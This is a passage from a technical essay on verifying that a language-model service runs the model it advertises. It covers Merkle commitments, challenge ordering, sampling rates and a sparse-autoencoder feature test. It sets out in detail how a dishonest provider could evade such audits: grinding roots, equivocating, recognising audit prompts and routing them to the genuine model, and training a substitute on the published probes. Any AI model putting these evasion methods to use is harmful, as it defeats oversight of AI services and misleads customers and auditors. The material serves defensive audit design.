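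The last hazard appears when a level has an odd number of hashes. Bitcoin, which stores each block's transactions in a Merkle tree, pairs the last hash with a copy of itself, so a block with transactions 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 has the same root as one with 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 5, 6. In 2012 Bitcoin's developers disclosed that an attacker could exploit this flaw, catalogued as CVE-2012-2459.

The attacker took a valid block, repeated its last transactions and sent the result to other computers in the network. Those computers rejected the altered block, since no block may contain a transaction twice, and recorded its hash as invalid. A block's hash covers the transactions only through the root, which the repetition had left unchanged, so the valid block had the same hash and the computers rejected it too. The repaired software recognises the repeated hashes and no longer records such a block's hash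 as invalid.

Under the same rule, a provider could pass off a session of six positions as one of eight. Liu's position labels would expose this, because the seventh leaf would carry the number 5. Certificate Transparency avoids copies by putting the largest power of two smaller than n in the left part when it splits n leaves, so it splits six leaves into four and two.

### Vector commitments and the cost of checking

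Ralph Merkle described the tree in his 1979 thesis, though people usually cite his 1987 paper on digital signatures. In 2013 Dario Catalano and Dario Fiore formally defined the general form of this tool, the vector commitment, which is a short commitment to an ordered list with a short proof for each position. The polynomial scheme of Baser and colleagues belongs to the same family.

Christ and colleagues prove that, for long enough vectors, checking a vector commitment that uses only a hash function takes at least as much computation as checking a Merkle tree, up to a constant factor. If the hash function takes inputs of θ bits, checking one entry of an n-bit vector requires at least on the order of log n / log θ hash evaluations. A Merkle tree whose nodes have many children achieves this bound.

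The proof imagines that Alice wants to send Bob n random bits. She sends a commitment to them and some of the hash inputs that the openings use. Bob runs the verifier's check on both possible values of each bit and keeps the value it accepts, and position binding ensures that this is the right one. If openings needed too few hash evaluations, Alice could manage with fewer than n bits in total, which is impossible because random bits cannot be compressed. With k evaluations per opening, a commitment of |c| bits and hashes of λ bits, the argument gives

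$$2 + (3k\theta)^k\,(|c| + \lambda) \geq n$$

The full result depends on a lemma whose proof OpenAI's Astra model produced and the researchers then rewrote. They had already proved a weaker version themselves.

The paper's title is stronger than the result an auditor can use. In an ordinary binary tree with SHA-256, θ is 512 and both |c| and λ are 256. The left side of the inequality is 786,434 for k = 1 and about 4.8 billion for k = 2. The inequality therefore requires only two evaluations for a vector of a million bits, where the binary tree takes about twenty. The theorem describes long-run growth, so these figures are only a rough guide, but they leave plenty of room for a scheme better than the binary tree at the size of a real trace.

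The tree that matches the bound would be unsafe at this size. It gives each node more children by shortening the hashes to $(\log_2 \theta)^2$ bits. When θ is 512, that is 81 bits, so an attacker would find a collision after about $2^{40}$ hash evaluations. The optimality result concerns the verifier's work and does not show that Merkle trees bind a provider more firmly than other schemes.

The bound does not apply to algebraic schemes, and some of them take the same time to check regardless of the vector's length. But each of their operations takes far more computation than a hash. Christ and colleagues cite a benchmark with 1,024 entries in which Merkle verification was 400 times faster than one such scheme. Hash-based schemes are also plausibly secure against quantum computers. For the traces of ordinary sessions, these practical considerations are a better reason to choose a Merkle tree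 than the theorem is.

### A root with nothing behind it

Position binding means that a provider can open each position to at most one value. It allows for positions that the provider can't open at all. For example, a provider could publish 32 random bytes as its root and be unable to open any position. Or it could hash real sketches for positions 1 to 4 and use random bytes in place of the right half of the tree. Baser and colleagues call a commitment a "binding handle to a unique vector", but their definition of binding doesn't guarantee such a vector, since a random root need not correspond to any vector that anyone knows.

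Tests of the opened values usually assume a complete trace. Anchuri and colleagues, for example, first analyse their test as if the server had handed over the whole trace and the client could look up any entry. They then replace the trace with a Merkle tree. This is safe only if the root represents a list of values that was already fixed when the provider published the root. Cryptographers establish this with an argument called extraction, which has two main forms.

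The simpler form uses the random-oracle model, which treats the hash function as a sealed box that returns a random 256-bit number for each new input and the same number whenever that input repeats. The only way to learn an input's hash is to submit the input to the box. An imaginary observer records every input the provider submits before it publishes the root.

The observer then looks for the root among the answers. The question that produced it contains the two hashes below, which the observer looks up the same way. In the toy tree, the root 60 came from the pair (23, 26), 23 came from (44, 62), 26 came from (47, 92), and so on down to the eight sketches. If the provider had made up the number 26, no question would have produced it, and the observer would conclude that positions 5 to 8 were empty.

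To fill an empty position later, the provider would need an input whose hash equals a number already fixed in the tree, and each attempt hits a given number with probability $2^{-256}$. A tree with 1,024 leaves contains 2,047 hashes, so even $2^{80}$ attempts to match any of them succeed with a probability below $2^{-165}$, far smaller than the $2^{-97}$ chance of finding a collision with the same effort. Apart from these chances, the provider can open only values that were part of an input it hashed before publishing the root. Eli Ben-Sasson, Alessandro Chiesa and Nicholas Spooner used extraction of this kind in 2016 for proofs that a prover writes without any exchange with the verifier.

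The sealed box and the observer exist only in the proof. SHA-256 is a public algorithm, and nobody can record everything a company computes. An older form of the argument does without the idealised box and requires only that collisions be hard to find. Cryptographers use it to analyse a protocol Joe Kilian published in 1992, in which a prover commits to a long proof with a Merkle tree and opens the places the verifier picks.

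Suppose we copy the provider's complete state at the moment it publishes the root, then ask each copy to open a different set of positions. One copy might get a request for position 5, and another for positions 5 and 6. Every copy that opens position 5 must show the same value, because two different values would yield a hash collision. With enough copies, we can collect a value for every position that the provider opens reasonably often. This is called rewinding, because it amounts to returning the provider to an earlier state and asking again.

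Rewinding gives a slightly weaker result, but it shows that the provider cannot adapt its answer to the request, which is what an auditor needs. It misses positions that the provider almost always refuses to open, and it doesn't prove that the provider had hashed every value before publication.

Neither form of extraction shows where the values came from. Baser and colleagues acknowledge the same limit for their own commitment checks, even though those checks have negligible error.

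### Why a refusal has to count as a failure

The provider cannot open an empty position, but this protects the verifier only if an unanswered request counts as a failed audit, whatever the excuse. Otherwise, a provider could easily cheat by letting M' write the reply, running M over only the first tenth of the session, committing to those sketches and filling the rest of the tree with random bytes. The sketches would be correct because the language models in question process text from left to right, so the activations at one position depend only on the tokens up to that point. The provider would do only roughly a tenth of the computation in a full pass through M.

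If the verifier asks for a position after the first tenth, the provider blames a disk fault. A lenient verifier keeps picking other positions until it picks one in the first tenth and accepts a genuine sketch. A strict verifier that picks positions at random catches the provider 90% of the time with one request, and misses only one case in 10,000 with four independent requests.

Honest providers sometimes lose data, so a workable rule might tolerate a few refusals, but a cheating provider can use all of that tolerance. If the verifier overlooks refusals in 1% of audited sessions, a provider can substitute M' in 1% of its sessions and refuse whenever the verifier audits one of them.

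*Sable* (2026), a proof system for checking language-model inference bit for bit, proposes that clients defend themselves by counting the refusals for each prompt or by sending their nonces only under a commitment that obliges the server to answer. In a Merkle audit, the provider could accompany the root with a signed promise to open any position of the session. Liu requires every audited session to carry a root but has no rule for a provider that then fails to open it. The promise would need a deadline, because otherwise a provider could put off an opening forever without refusing.

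## Why the root must come before the choice of positions

A provider can build a correct Merkle tree and still cheat if it builds the tree after learning what the verifier wants to see. In parallel serving, the provider waits for the verifier's request and then runs M on the stored session. It could then hash M's genuine trace and open it correctly with only a few milliseconds of extra work. Pre-commitment prevents this by fixing the order of three messages.

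1. The provider sends the reply y and the root R of the session's trace.
2. The verifier stores R, draws a random number ρ and sends it. This number, which cryptographers call the challenge, determines the positions to open.
3. The provider opens those positions. The verifier checks each authentication path against R and then tests the opened values.

Anchuri and colleagues build this order into their definition of security, which models a cheating provider as two algorithms. The first produces the reply and the root before ρ exists. The second receives ρ and can produce only the openings. The provider and the verifier derive the positions from ρ by the same public rule, so the provider cannot replace a requested position with a more convenient one. The verifier rejects the session if any required value is missing. In Liu's version, the verifier names random positions directly, which has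 the same effect.

The order changes what a cheating provider has to achieve. Let A(q, a) mean that the verifier accepts answer a to request q. Without an earlier root, the provider needs

$$\forall q\ \exists a:\ A(q,a)$$

For every request there must be some acceptable answer, and the provider can compute it after seeing the request. With an earlier root, it needs

$$\exists T\ \forall q:\ A(q,T_q)$$

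A single trace T must contain an acceptable answer to every request (or nearly every one, since the verifier only samples), and the provider must have T before the verifier makes any request. A provider that runs M on demand meets the first condition by running M only in the few sessions that the verifier audits. To have T in advance, it must already have run M over the session or hold a forgery that works at almost every position.

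Liu compared the two orders using the same test and thresholds for 11 substitute models, four served in place of Qwen3-1.7B and seven in place of Gemma-2-2B. All 11 passed when the verifier asked for values after service, with scores in the middle of the honest range, but all 11 failed when the providers had to commit first. The passes were inevitable because those providers answered from M itself. In the runs that failed, every provider had committed to its substitute's trace. The comparison did not include a provider that runs M over every session to build its root.

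### How many positions to open

Suppose that a fraction d of the positions under a root would fail if the verifier opened them. One random choice misses the bad positions with probability 1 − d, so k independent choices all miss them with probability

$$(1-d)^k$$

In a session of 1,000 positions with 50 bad ones, the bad fraction d is 0.05, and 20 openings all miss the bad positions with probability $0.95^{20} = 0.358$, so the verifier detects the fraud 64% of the time. It needs 90 openings to reach 99%. If only one position is bad, 20 openings find it 2% of the time.

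| Bad positions in 1,000 | Miss rate, 4 openings | 10 openings | 20 openings | 90 openings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.6% | 99.0% | 98.0% | 91.4% |
| 50 | 81.5% | 59.9% | 35.8% | 1.0% |
| 500 | 6.3% | 0.1% | 0.0001% | practically 0 |

Choosing positions without repeats helps slightly, cutting the 35.8% to 35.5%. The formula holds even if the bad positions form a single block or lie where the provider thinks the verifier is least likely to look, because the provider fixed them when it published the root and only the verifier's choice is random.

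Wang and colleagues use a convenient approximation. To keep the chance of a miss below δ, it is enough to open

$$k \geq \frac{1}{d}\,\ln\frac{1}{\delta}$$

positions. For d = 0.05 and δ = 0.01 this gives 93, close to the exact answer of 90. The session's length does not appear in the formula, so a verifier needs no more openings for 100,000 positions than for 1,000 if the same share is bad. For one bad position in 1,000, the formula gives 4,606 openings, and the verifier would do better to read the whole trace.

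Each opening also gives an honest provider another chance to fail. Liu allows for a false-alarm rate of 1% per opening and at most 10% per session, which limits the verifier to ten openings. Ten openings give a 99% chance of detecting fraud only if at least 37% of the positions would fail. Ten openings are enough for the fraud Liu has in mind, where M' computes the whole session, but a provider could mix genuine and false positions.

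A provider can easily produce such a mixture by using M to process the prompt and M' to generate the reply. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), a proof system for commercial language-model services, gives the example of a 10,000-token prompt with a 500-token reply, where the reply accounts for about 5% of the computation. In that case only 500 of the 10,500 positions are bad, and 20 openings spread over the whole session miss all of them 38% of the time. Song's proof system therefore samples the prompt and the reply separately. In a Merkle audit, a single opening reserved for the reply would be certain to land on a bad position.

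The formula needs adjusting when the test does not choose positions independently. Anchuri and colleagues' test follows a random path through the network, checking one neuron in each layer. If the provider alters a single neuron in a layer of N, one path detects it with probability at most 1/N. For a layer of 4,096 neurons, a 99% chance of detecting the change would require about 18,900 paths. Running a different model alters far more than one neuron, and in their experiments with substitute models, they found differences on every path they tested. Sampling is therefore much better at detecting cheating that affects much of the trace than at detecting a few carefully placed changes.

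### The compiler theorem

These calculations treat the committed trace as a fixed list. Anchuri and colleagues justify this with a theorem about their "compiler", a general method for turning a test of a fully readable trace into a protocol that uses a commitment.

Suppose that a cheating provider passes the test with probability at most ε when the verifier can read any entry of the trace. The compiled protocol uses the three messages above. Both sides run the test with ρ as its source of randomness, and the provider opens every entry that the test reads. According to the theorem, a provider with feasible computing power passes the new protocol with probability at most

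$$\varepsilon + \text{negl}(\lambda)$$

The second term is negligible in the hash length λ and covers the chance of breaking the commitment.

Anchuri and colleagues only sketch the proof. They call the approach standard and refer readers to Kilian's protocol and the 2016 work of Ben-Sasson, Chiesa and Spooner. The sketch omits the extraction argument, but that argument is well established, so there is little reason to doubt the theorem. The sketch also does not calculate the size of the negligible term for a particular hash function and number of openings.

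The theorem preserves the strength of a test without adding to it, so a weak test still produces a weak protocol when a Merkle root is added. Anchuri and colleagues state the theorem for three kinds of provider, each with its own ε: those that commit to the real trace of another model, those that run another model but forge the trace, and those that do anything at all. They leave the last case as an open problem for language models, because a provider that tampers with the output in more sophisticated ways can make their path test's detection rate very low.

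The theorem also applies to a single run in which ρ is random and arrives after the root. Most practical ways to defeat pre-commitment break one of these conditions.

### Positions the provider can predict

If the provider knows the positions before it publishes the root, the chance of detection falls to zero however many positions the verifier opens. The provider can put genuine sketches at those positions and fill the rest of the tree with arbitrary data. It can predict the positions without a leak if the verifier always opens the last token, reuses last week's positions or derives them from the time of day. The verifier therefore has to draw a fresh, unpredictable number to choose the positions after it receives the root.

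Knowing the positions in advance saves the provider little computation within one session. To get a genuine sketch at position t, the provider must run M over everything up to t, at least as far as the probe layer. The last of 20 random positions in a session of 1,000 falls, on average, at about position 953, so the provider would still have to run M over an average of about 95% of the session. It saves much more if it knows which sessions the verifier will audit, because it can then skip M entirely in the others.

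### Trying many roots

When no verifier is online to send a random number, the provider can hash the root and use the result to select the positions, a common shortcut called the Fiat–Shamir method. Anyone can repeat the calculation later. The provider cannot choose the positions directly, because any change to the trace changes the root and therefore the positions. But before publishing anything, it can compute the positions and, if it dislikes them, change the trace and try again, which cryptographers call grinding.

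Take the session with 50 bad positions and 20 openings, where any one root passes 36% of the time. If the positions include a bad one, the provider changes a meaningless number in one of the bad leaves and gets a new root with a new set of positions. In a tree of 1,024 leaves, updating the root takes 11 hashes. The chance that at least one of five roots passes is

$$1-(1-0.36)^5 = 0.89$$

The provider publishes that root, and nobody sees the ones it discarded. Opening 90 positions instead of 20 hardly helps, because about one root in 100 still passes. The provider can find one with roughly 1,100 hashes for the roots and 100 for the challenges, which take a laptop about a millisecond.

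One defence is to open so many positions that even an enormous number of tries is unlikely to succeed. Song assumes a provider that abandons and retries proofs at will, up to $2^{64}$ times over the life of the service, and wants its total chance of success to stay below $2^{-40}$. If σ is the smallest share of bad computation that the scheme aims to catch, this requires roughly

$$2^{64}\,(1-\sigma)^k \leq 2^{-40}$$

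For σ = 0.5, the formula gives a rough estimate of 104 samples. Song uses 105 in each of three separate pools, or 315 in total. For σ = 0.1, the total rises to 2,073.

The same standard is impractical for the session with 50 bad positions. By the formula, the verifier would need about 1,400 openings, which is more than the number of positions in the session. Even if it never opened the same position twice, it would have to open about three quarters of the trace. Challenges derived from the root are therefore reasonable when the scheme needs to catch only large-scale cheating and each opening is short.

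The remedy that needs fewer samples is to draw randomness from outside the provider's control after the root is public. Song also describes a mode with an external seed, which needs 153 samples instead of 315. Part of that reduction arises because the external-seed mode allows an error of $2^{-20}$ and assumes at most $2^{30}$ tries. With the same error target of $2^{-40}$ and the same three pools, it would need about 210.

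The simplest external source of randomness is the verifier. But if the verifier picks the positions in private, outsiders cannot tell whether the provider suggested them. If the two parties want to convince the public, they can use a randomness beacon, a service that publishes a new random number at fixed times. They hash the next number together with the root to get the positions, and anyone can check that the provider opened those positions.

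### The last machine to post

In Wang and colleagues' VeriLLM, one machine computes each part of the model and several others, called checkers here, repeat the computation. Each checker posts a root for its own result on a blockchain before it receives the result it is supposed to check, so it can't copy that result instead of repeating the computation. The protocol chooses which positions the checkers must open only after they have posted their roots. Wang and colleagues call this rule commit-then-sample.

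In their security analysis, the seed for choosing positions is the hash of all the posted roots:

$$R = \text{Hash}(r_1, r_2, \dots, r_n)$$

They state as a lemma that no participant can predict the positions when it commits, provided the hash behaves like a random oracle. This holds for a checker that posts while other roots are still missing. But the last checker to post can read the other n − 1 roots and compute the seed for any root it might choose. It can grind just as a lone provider can, with the same 89% chance after five tries in the example above.

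The full protocol blocks this attack by deriving the seed from a verifiable random function (VRF) instead. A VRF resembles a hash function that only the holder of a secret key can compute, but anyone can check the result with the matching public key. The scheduler, which assigns work to the machines, holds the secret key and applies the function to the request's hash, the stage of the model and all the posted roots. The last checker doesn't have the key, so it cannot compare the seeds that different candidate roots would produce. The scheduler must also register its public key before it coordinates any work, so it cannot try several keys after it sees the roots.

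The last checker therefore cannot grind on its own, but it can if the scheduler helps. The scheduler could compute the positions for many candidate roots and tell the checker which one to post. The VRF's proof would not expose this, because the output is correct for the roots on the blockchain. Wang and colleagues allow for a dishonest scheduler, but the safeguards they describe are aimed at forged hidden states, censorship and biased assignment of work. The scheduler could not compute the positions in advance if the VRF's input also included a beacon number published after the posting deadline. Splitting the secret key among several parties would also make collusion harder.

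Wang and colleagues found that removing the VRF made collusion 6.4 times as successful, and that removing the Merkle commitments let 17.2% of tampering with hidden states go undetected. The first figure is hard to interpret because they don't give the underlying rate of collusion. Cutting the share of sampled values from 1% to 0.2% raised the miss rate from below 0.01% to 1.6%, which is consistent with the formula. If a given number of samples misses tampering 1.6% of the time, five times as many should miss it with probability $0.016^5$, or about one in a billion.

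### Late, conflicting and replacement roots

A root that arrives after the opening request is worthless, so both sides need a record of which came first. The verifier can create this record by quoting the root in its request and signing the request. The verifier could not quote a root it had never seen, so the signed request proves that the root already existed.

Delay alone doesn't save the provider any computation if it must eventually produce a genuine trace for every session. Song similarly notes, in discussing proofs, that recomputing a valid trace afterwards takes at least as much computation as honest service. But a longer delay gives the provider more time to learn which sessions interest the verifier, perhaps because a customer has complained about a reply. A protocol should therefore set a deadline soon after the end of the reply and count a session without a root as a failure.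 VeriLLM also has a deadline for posting roots, after which it goes ahead with sampling.

A provider might also send different roots to different parties, which cryptographers call equivocation. Suppose it sends a customer the root of an M' trace along with the reply. When an auditor later asks about the session, the provider runs M, builds a new tree and claims that the new root is the original. Every opening matches this second root. Position binding doesn't prevent this, because it only stops the provider from opening one position to two different values under the same root.

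The auditor can expose the switch by getting the root from the customer. If the provider signed each root along with the session's identifier, the two signatures prove that it cheated.

Customers and auditors will not always be in contact, so a public log is safer. The provider enters each root in a list that anyone can read and nobody can rewrite, much as Certificate Transparency does for website certificates. The log's operator might also show different versions to different readers, so readers need to compare the signed summaries they receive. A blockchain provides a shared, timestamped record but charges fees. Wang and colleagues put VeriLLM's total blockchain fees at $0.0032 per task, or $3,200 a day at a million tasks a day.

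Batching would cut the number of entries. A provider with a million sessions a day handles about 700 a minute. It could hash each minute's session roots into another Merkle tree and publish only the top hash. The path from a session root to the top hash would add ten hashes, or 320 bytes, to an audit. The verifier would have to wait until the top hash was public before drawing any positions.

The provider can also retry by refusing to open a position. Suppose it is asked to open a bad position, reports a crash, reruns the session and publishes a new root. If the verifier accepts the new root and draws new positions, each claimed crash works like another attempt at grinding, even though the randomness came from outside. A new root for the same session should therefore never replace the original or erase a failure to open it.

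To keep failures by honest providers rare, Song targets at most one failed proof in about a million responses, and the design includes a public policy on refusals and deadlines and a public log of outages. Frequent failures would also create a privacy problem, because customers could learn something about the model's hidden activations from the pattern of failures if the provider's ability to produce a proof depended on them.

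### Choosing the session

The verifier must also wait until the provider has published the root before choosing which session to audit. If the provider knows that the verifier will audit session 812, it can run M for that session and M' for all the others. The root for session 812 will be genuine, and so will every value the verifier asks for. Liu therefore requires a root with every reply and has the verifier audit a random subset of sessions. The provider should publish the roots for the whole batch before anyone draws the subset, which could be done using the next number from a beacon.

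Suppose that a provider substitutes M' in a share s of its sessions, the verifier audits a share q, and an audit of a bad session detects the substitution with probability p. The provider escapes detection over n sessions with probability

$$(1-sqp)^n$$

With s = 10%, q = 1% and p = 64%, the verifier has a 99% chance of catching at least one substitution within about 7,200 sessions. A service with a million sessions a day handles that many in about ten minutes. Anchuri and colleagues use this effect to argue that a modest detection rate per query can be enough for a large service.

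These audits support a conclusion about the service as a whole. Suppose 300 random sessions all pass a test that never misses a bad session. If the provider substituted M' in 1% of sessions, all 300 would pass less than 5% of the time, so the true rate is probably below 1%. But a customer whose session was not in the sample learns nothing specific about it, and such sessions are out of scope in Liu's threat model.

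Anchuri and colleagues also suggest penalties large enough to make cheating unprofitable. If honest service costs c per session and M' costs a tenth as much, substitution saves 0.9c. When the verifier audits 1% of sessions and always detects a substitution, a penalty above 90c removes the expected gain. But if false alarms reached the limit of Liu's budget, a tenth of honest audits would fail, and an honest provider would lose $0.01 \times 0.1 \times 90c = 0.09c$ per session, or 9% of its costs, in undeserved penalties. Imposing the penalty only after several failures would be better.

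The verifier should audit a fixed share of sessions rather than a fixed number. Song's threat model includes providers that collude with customers. Such a provider could flood its own service with short sessions that it serves honestly. If the verifier audits 100 sessions a day, it becomes less likely to pick a real customer's session as this extra traffic grows. If it audits 1% of all sessions, the number of audits grows with the traffic.

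### Audits the provider can recognise

All of this assumes that the provider can't tell which sessions will be audited when it decides which model to run. But in many audits, the auditor sends its own test prompts. A provider that recognises them can use the routing trick that Cai and colleagues described for text-based audits. It runs M only on the test prompts, commits to M's trace before any challenge and opens every position correctly. The protocol still works as designed, because the provider did run M in the audited sessions.

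The provider may also recognise an auditor from a new account or an unusual pattern of requests. Liu's test is exposed to this risk because its reference values come from 96 published prompts, and a provider can easily spot a session that consists of one of them.

The best remedy is to audit ordinary customer sessions and select them only after their roots are public. By then the provider has already chosen which model to run, and learning about the audit can't change that choice. This approach requires the customer's consent to share the prompt and reply with the auditor, and a test that works on arbitrary text. If the auditor must send its own prompts, it can at least write new ones, use several ordinary accounts and spread its requests over time.

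VeriLLM tries to hide audits from the machines that perform the work. A machine receives the same message format and uses the same interface whether it is serving a customer or checking another machine. The disguise probably works only for a while. A machine serving a customer reads the prompt and then computes the reply one token at a time, while a machine doing a check processes the whole conversation in one pass, and no further tokens follow. This difference may reveal that the task was a check, but by then the machine has already returned its result.

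Song has the provider prove every response instead of only those in selected sessions, which leaves no unaudited sessions in which to cheat. That would make hidden audits unnecessary, but it takes far more computation than publishing a Merkle root. In the prototype's external-seed mode, a proof for Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion parameters, took about 450 seconds on a GPU.

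## Testing opened values against reference features

After a valid opening, the verifier knows the provider fixed these 32 features before the audit, but not whether M would have produced them. To check this, Liu's verifier compares them with a published table of M's features on 96 fixed prompts, called probes.

The probes come from earlier research on circuits, the parts of a network that carry out a recognisable task. Their eight classes include factual recall, arithmetic, commonsense, syntax, indirect object identification and induction. A typical prompt for indirect object identification is "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Induction prompts contain a sequence that starts to repeat, and the model should continue the repetition.

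For each probe, the library lists M's 32 strongest features, with two numbers for each. The reference value μ is the feature's usual strength when M reads that prompt, and the noise scale σ measures how much the strength varies between honest runs. With 96 probes, the library has 96 × 32 = 3,072 entries. Some features recur across probes, so the library for Qwen3-1.7B contains only 1,472 different features, one of which appears in 66 probes.

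Liu also hoped that well-studied tasks would make a failed audit easier to interpret. If so, switching off the top features of one class should damage that class's task more than the others. This happened in three of the four classes tested, all except induction, but the scoring doesn't depend on it.

### The score

Let $v_{i,s}$ be the opened value of the feature in entry s of probe i, or zero if the provider's sketch omits that feature. The score is the average distance from the reference, measured in units of honest noise:

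$$z = \frac{1}{96 \cdot 32} \sum_{i=1}^{96} \sum_{s=1}^{32} \frac{|v_{i,s} - \mu_{i,s}|}{\sigma_{i,s}}$$

The verifier rejects the provider if z exceeds a fixed threshold. Here is an invented probe with two features instead of 32:

| | Reference μ | Noise σ | Honest value | Penalty | Substitute's value | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 7 | 3.0 | 0.1 | 3.05 | 0.5 | 2.6 | 4 |
| Feature 12 | 1.0 | 0.05 | 0.98 | 0.4 | missing | 20 |
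| Average | | | | 0.45 | | 12 |

Most of the substitute's score comes from the missing feature. In the Qwen3 library, omitting a feature adds 22.78 to the score at the median entry, 57.38 on average and 2,350 at the worst entry. A sketch with none of the reference features therefore gets a "blank score" of 57.38. A substitute that scores near 57 has done no better than a provider that submitted nothing relevant.

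Averaging over many probes helps only against a subtle substitute. The unadapted substitutes from other models were so far from the reference that a sequential test could reject them after one probe. To measure what the other 95 probes add, Liu simulated weaker deviations by mixing 0.2% of a substitute's features with 99.8% of M's. A random dishonest run outscored a random honest one 63% of the time with one probe and 93% of the time with 96, where guessing would give 50%. Most of the improvement came from the first 32 or so probes.

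The number of features in a sketch seems to matter less. When Liu rescored one of the stronger attacks using four features per probe instead of 32, the ratio of its score to the highest honest score rose from 4.64 to 4.99. A sketch of four features would take 24 bytes instead of 192. This result comes from a single attack, though, and a smaller sketch would also give a forger fewer features to imitate.

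### Calibrating the noise

Honest runs of one model differ slightly because of rounding. *IMMACULATE* (2026), a framework for auditing language-model services, gives the usual reason to think a verifier can allow for this. Distances between runs that differ only by numerical error should follow a stable, predictable distribution, whereas a substituted model should produce larger, structured deviations. The drift between Liu's honest runs was 2.1% at the median and 6.5% at the 95th percentile.

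The alternative is to remove the rounding differences altogether. *Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026) does this by proving the computation of a fixed-point version of the model, in which the order of additions doesn't affect the result. But this version and the ordinary model agreed on the most likely token at only about 85% of some 335,000 test positions. A provider that wanted exact checks would have to serve a noticeably different model, so a tolerance is more practical for now.

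A tolerance works only if the calibration runs cover the settings that honest providers will use. Liu's first attempt with Gemma-2-2B failed because it covered only eight combinations of number format, attention kernel (the routine that computes one part of each layer) and position. Some features barely moved across those runs, so their noise scales, σ, came out close to zero. When a new setting moved one of these features slightly, the deviation was more than 1,000 times σ. One such entry alone adds about 0.33 to the score, and some honest runs scored about 58. Recalibrating with 32 combinations brought the honest scores down to 1.09 or less.

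The threshold for Qwen3-1.7B also had to change. The first 64 honest runs scored at most 1.12, so Liu set the threshold at 1.13. Those runs had all used the same attention kernel, so Liu added 48 honest runs with two kernels and new random seeds for each probe's companion inputs. Half of the new runs, 24 in all, scored above 1.13 and would have failed the audit. The choice of kernel had little effect, with medians of 0.958 and 1.002. The new seeds had a much larger effect, raising the median from 0.671 to 0.959.

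The final threshold, 1.509, is the highest of the 112 scores, so none of them exceeded it. Assuming independent runs, Liu derives a 95% upper limit of 2.64% on the false-alarm rate from this result. The runs are not independent, though, because they come in groups of four that share a number format, kernel and seed, and scores within a group have a correlation of 0.88. If each group counts as a single run, there are 28 runs and the upper limit is about 10%. To support the 1% rate that the protocol allows per opening, Liu would need about 300 independent honest runs without a failure.

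The correlation does reduce false alarms per session, because an honest provider that passes one opening will probably pass the next. Liu estimates that with a 1% false-alarm rate per opening, four openings would produce a false alarm in 1.9% of sessions, compared with 3.9% if the openings were independent.

For Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, 64 runs each gave a threshold of 1.09, and the two values agree to within 0.0001. Liu takes this as evidence, though not conclusive, that the method will carry over to much larger models. I would expect similar thresholds anyway,

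 because the score divides every deviation by its own noise scale. If the noise followed a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the average penalty would be about 0.8 on any model, whatever its size. A stable threshold also says little about whether substitutes for a larger model would still score far above it.

Liu generated the honest runs by varying settings, rather than collecting them from a live service. A commercial provider might split a model across several processors, mix many customers' requests in one batch or update its software every week. Given the results with new seeds on Qwen3 and new settings on Gemma, a verifier should expect some of these changes to push honest scores past the published thresholds.

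### How the substitutes scored

A substitute's hidden states usually differ in size from M's. For example, those of Qwen3-0.6B have 1,024 numbers, while those of Qwen3-1.7B have 2,048. When the sizes differ, a dishonest provider must convert the substitute's hidden states to M's size before feeding them to M's encoder. The simplest attacks used only this conversion, and the stronger ones also trained the substitute to imitate M. The lowest score in each group was as follows.

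| Advertised model | Attack | Lowest score | Multiple of threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Four other models, converted only | 52.4 | 34.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Substitute trained on the probes | 4.19 | 2.78 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | White-box training | 4.99 | 3.31 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Substitute trained on the probes | 105.89 | 97.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B | White-box training | 133.86 | 122.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B, converted only | 283.3 | 260 |
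| Gemma-2-9B | Substitute trained on the probes | 43.7 | 40.1 |

Every attack failed. The number of attackers is given as 17 in the abstract and 33 in the caption of the full results table. Many of the 33 are variants of the same few recipes. Each trained attack ran once, except for a few repeats with different seeds.

The four converted models on Qwen3-1.7B scored 52.4 (Phi-3.5-mini), 62.8 (Qwen3-0.6B), 69.2 (Qwen2.5-1.5B) and 81.3 (OLMo-2-7B). Liu calls all four "cross-family", although Qwen3-0.6B is from the same family as the model it replaced. These scores lie on either side of the blank score of 57.38, so the converted features were about as useful to the attacker as no features. The conversions were poor, and on held-out text two of the four predicted M's hidden states less accurately than a constant guess of the average. The test clearly rejects a crude imitation, but these results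 don't show how good an imitation must be to pass.

The trained substitute is more informative. The attacker, who could read the whole library, trained a modified Qwen3-0.6B to reproduce M's hidden states on the 96 probes. This took 24 minutes on a rented GPU and cost about $0.32. Training lowered the score from 57.38 to 4.19, and to 2.60 on the induction probes alone, both still above the threshold of 1.509.

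The training also made the substitute worse at ordinary text. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 21.2 to 32.8. Perplexity rose far more on the Gemma models, 436-fold for the 2B target and 30-fold for the 9B target. This damage would deter a provider from using the trained substitute to write its replies. But a provider could use the untrained M' for the replies and the trained copy only for the sketches, which would take a second pass through a model that needs little compute.

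In the white-box attack, the attacker could also calculate how each small change to the substitute would affect the score and train against the score directly. Liu reports a best result of 4.99 and concludes that this access did not help within the training budget. But the run that reached 4.99 was trained with no weight on the score. It used the same objective as the attack that reached 4.19, for longer. The six Qwen3 runs that did train against the score ended between 7.40 and 57.38, and both extremes came from the same setting with different seeds. Several runs ruined the model's language ability.

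The results are erratic, which suggests that the training went badly, not that the attackers had reached a limit. A larger modification of the substitute scored worse than a smaller one, 6.42 against 4.19, even though it could represent everything the smaller one could. When Liu added a reward for predicting ordinary text well, perplexity was higher than without it, at 51 and 63. Someone with more patience and a few hundred dollars would probably get below 4.19. It is unknown whether they would get below 1.509, and Liu places longer training and full retraining outside the threat model.

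Liu argues that a wider SAE makes detection stronger. The results for converted substitutes support this, as the baseline score rose from 206 on Gemma-2-2B to 280 on Gemma-2-9B, but the score for trained substitutes fell from 105.89 to 43.7. Liu considers the trained 9B result stronger "per unit of honest noise" because that model's SAE is eight times as wide, but the score is already in those units. Since the thresholds are also equal, the margin against the best attack shrank by more than half.

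None of the attackers in the results table is a quantized copy of M, although quantization is among the most likely ways for a provider to save money. A quantized copy needs no conversion, and its hidden states should be much closer to M's than those of another model. An 8-bit copy might even fall within the range of honest noise. The simulation with 0.2% mixtures suggests that averaging over probes would help detect quantized copies, but it does not replace testing real ones.

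The experiments use models with at most 9 billion parameters. The preprint has a single author and does not appear to have been independently replicated. Liu promises to release the code, the probe library and the honest runs upon publication.

### A bound that honest runs break

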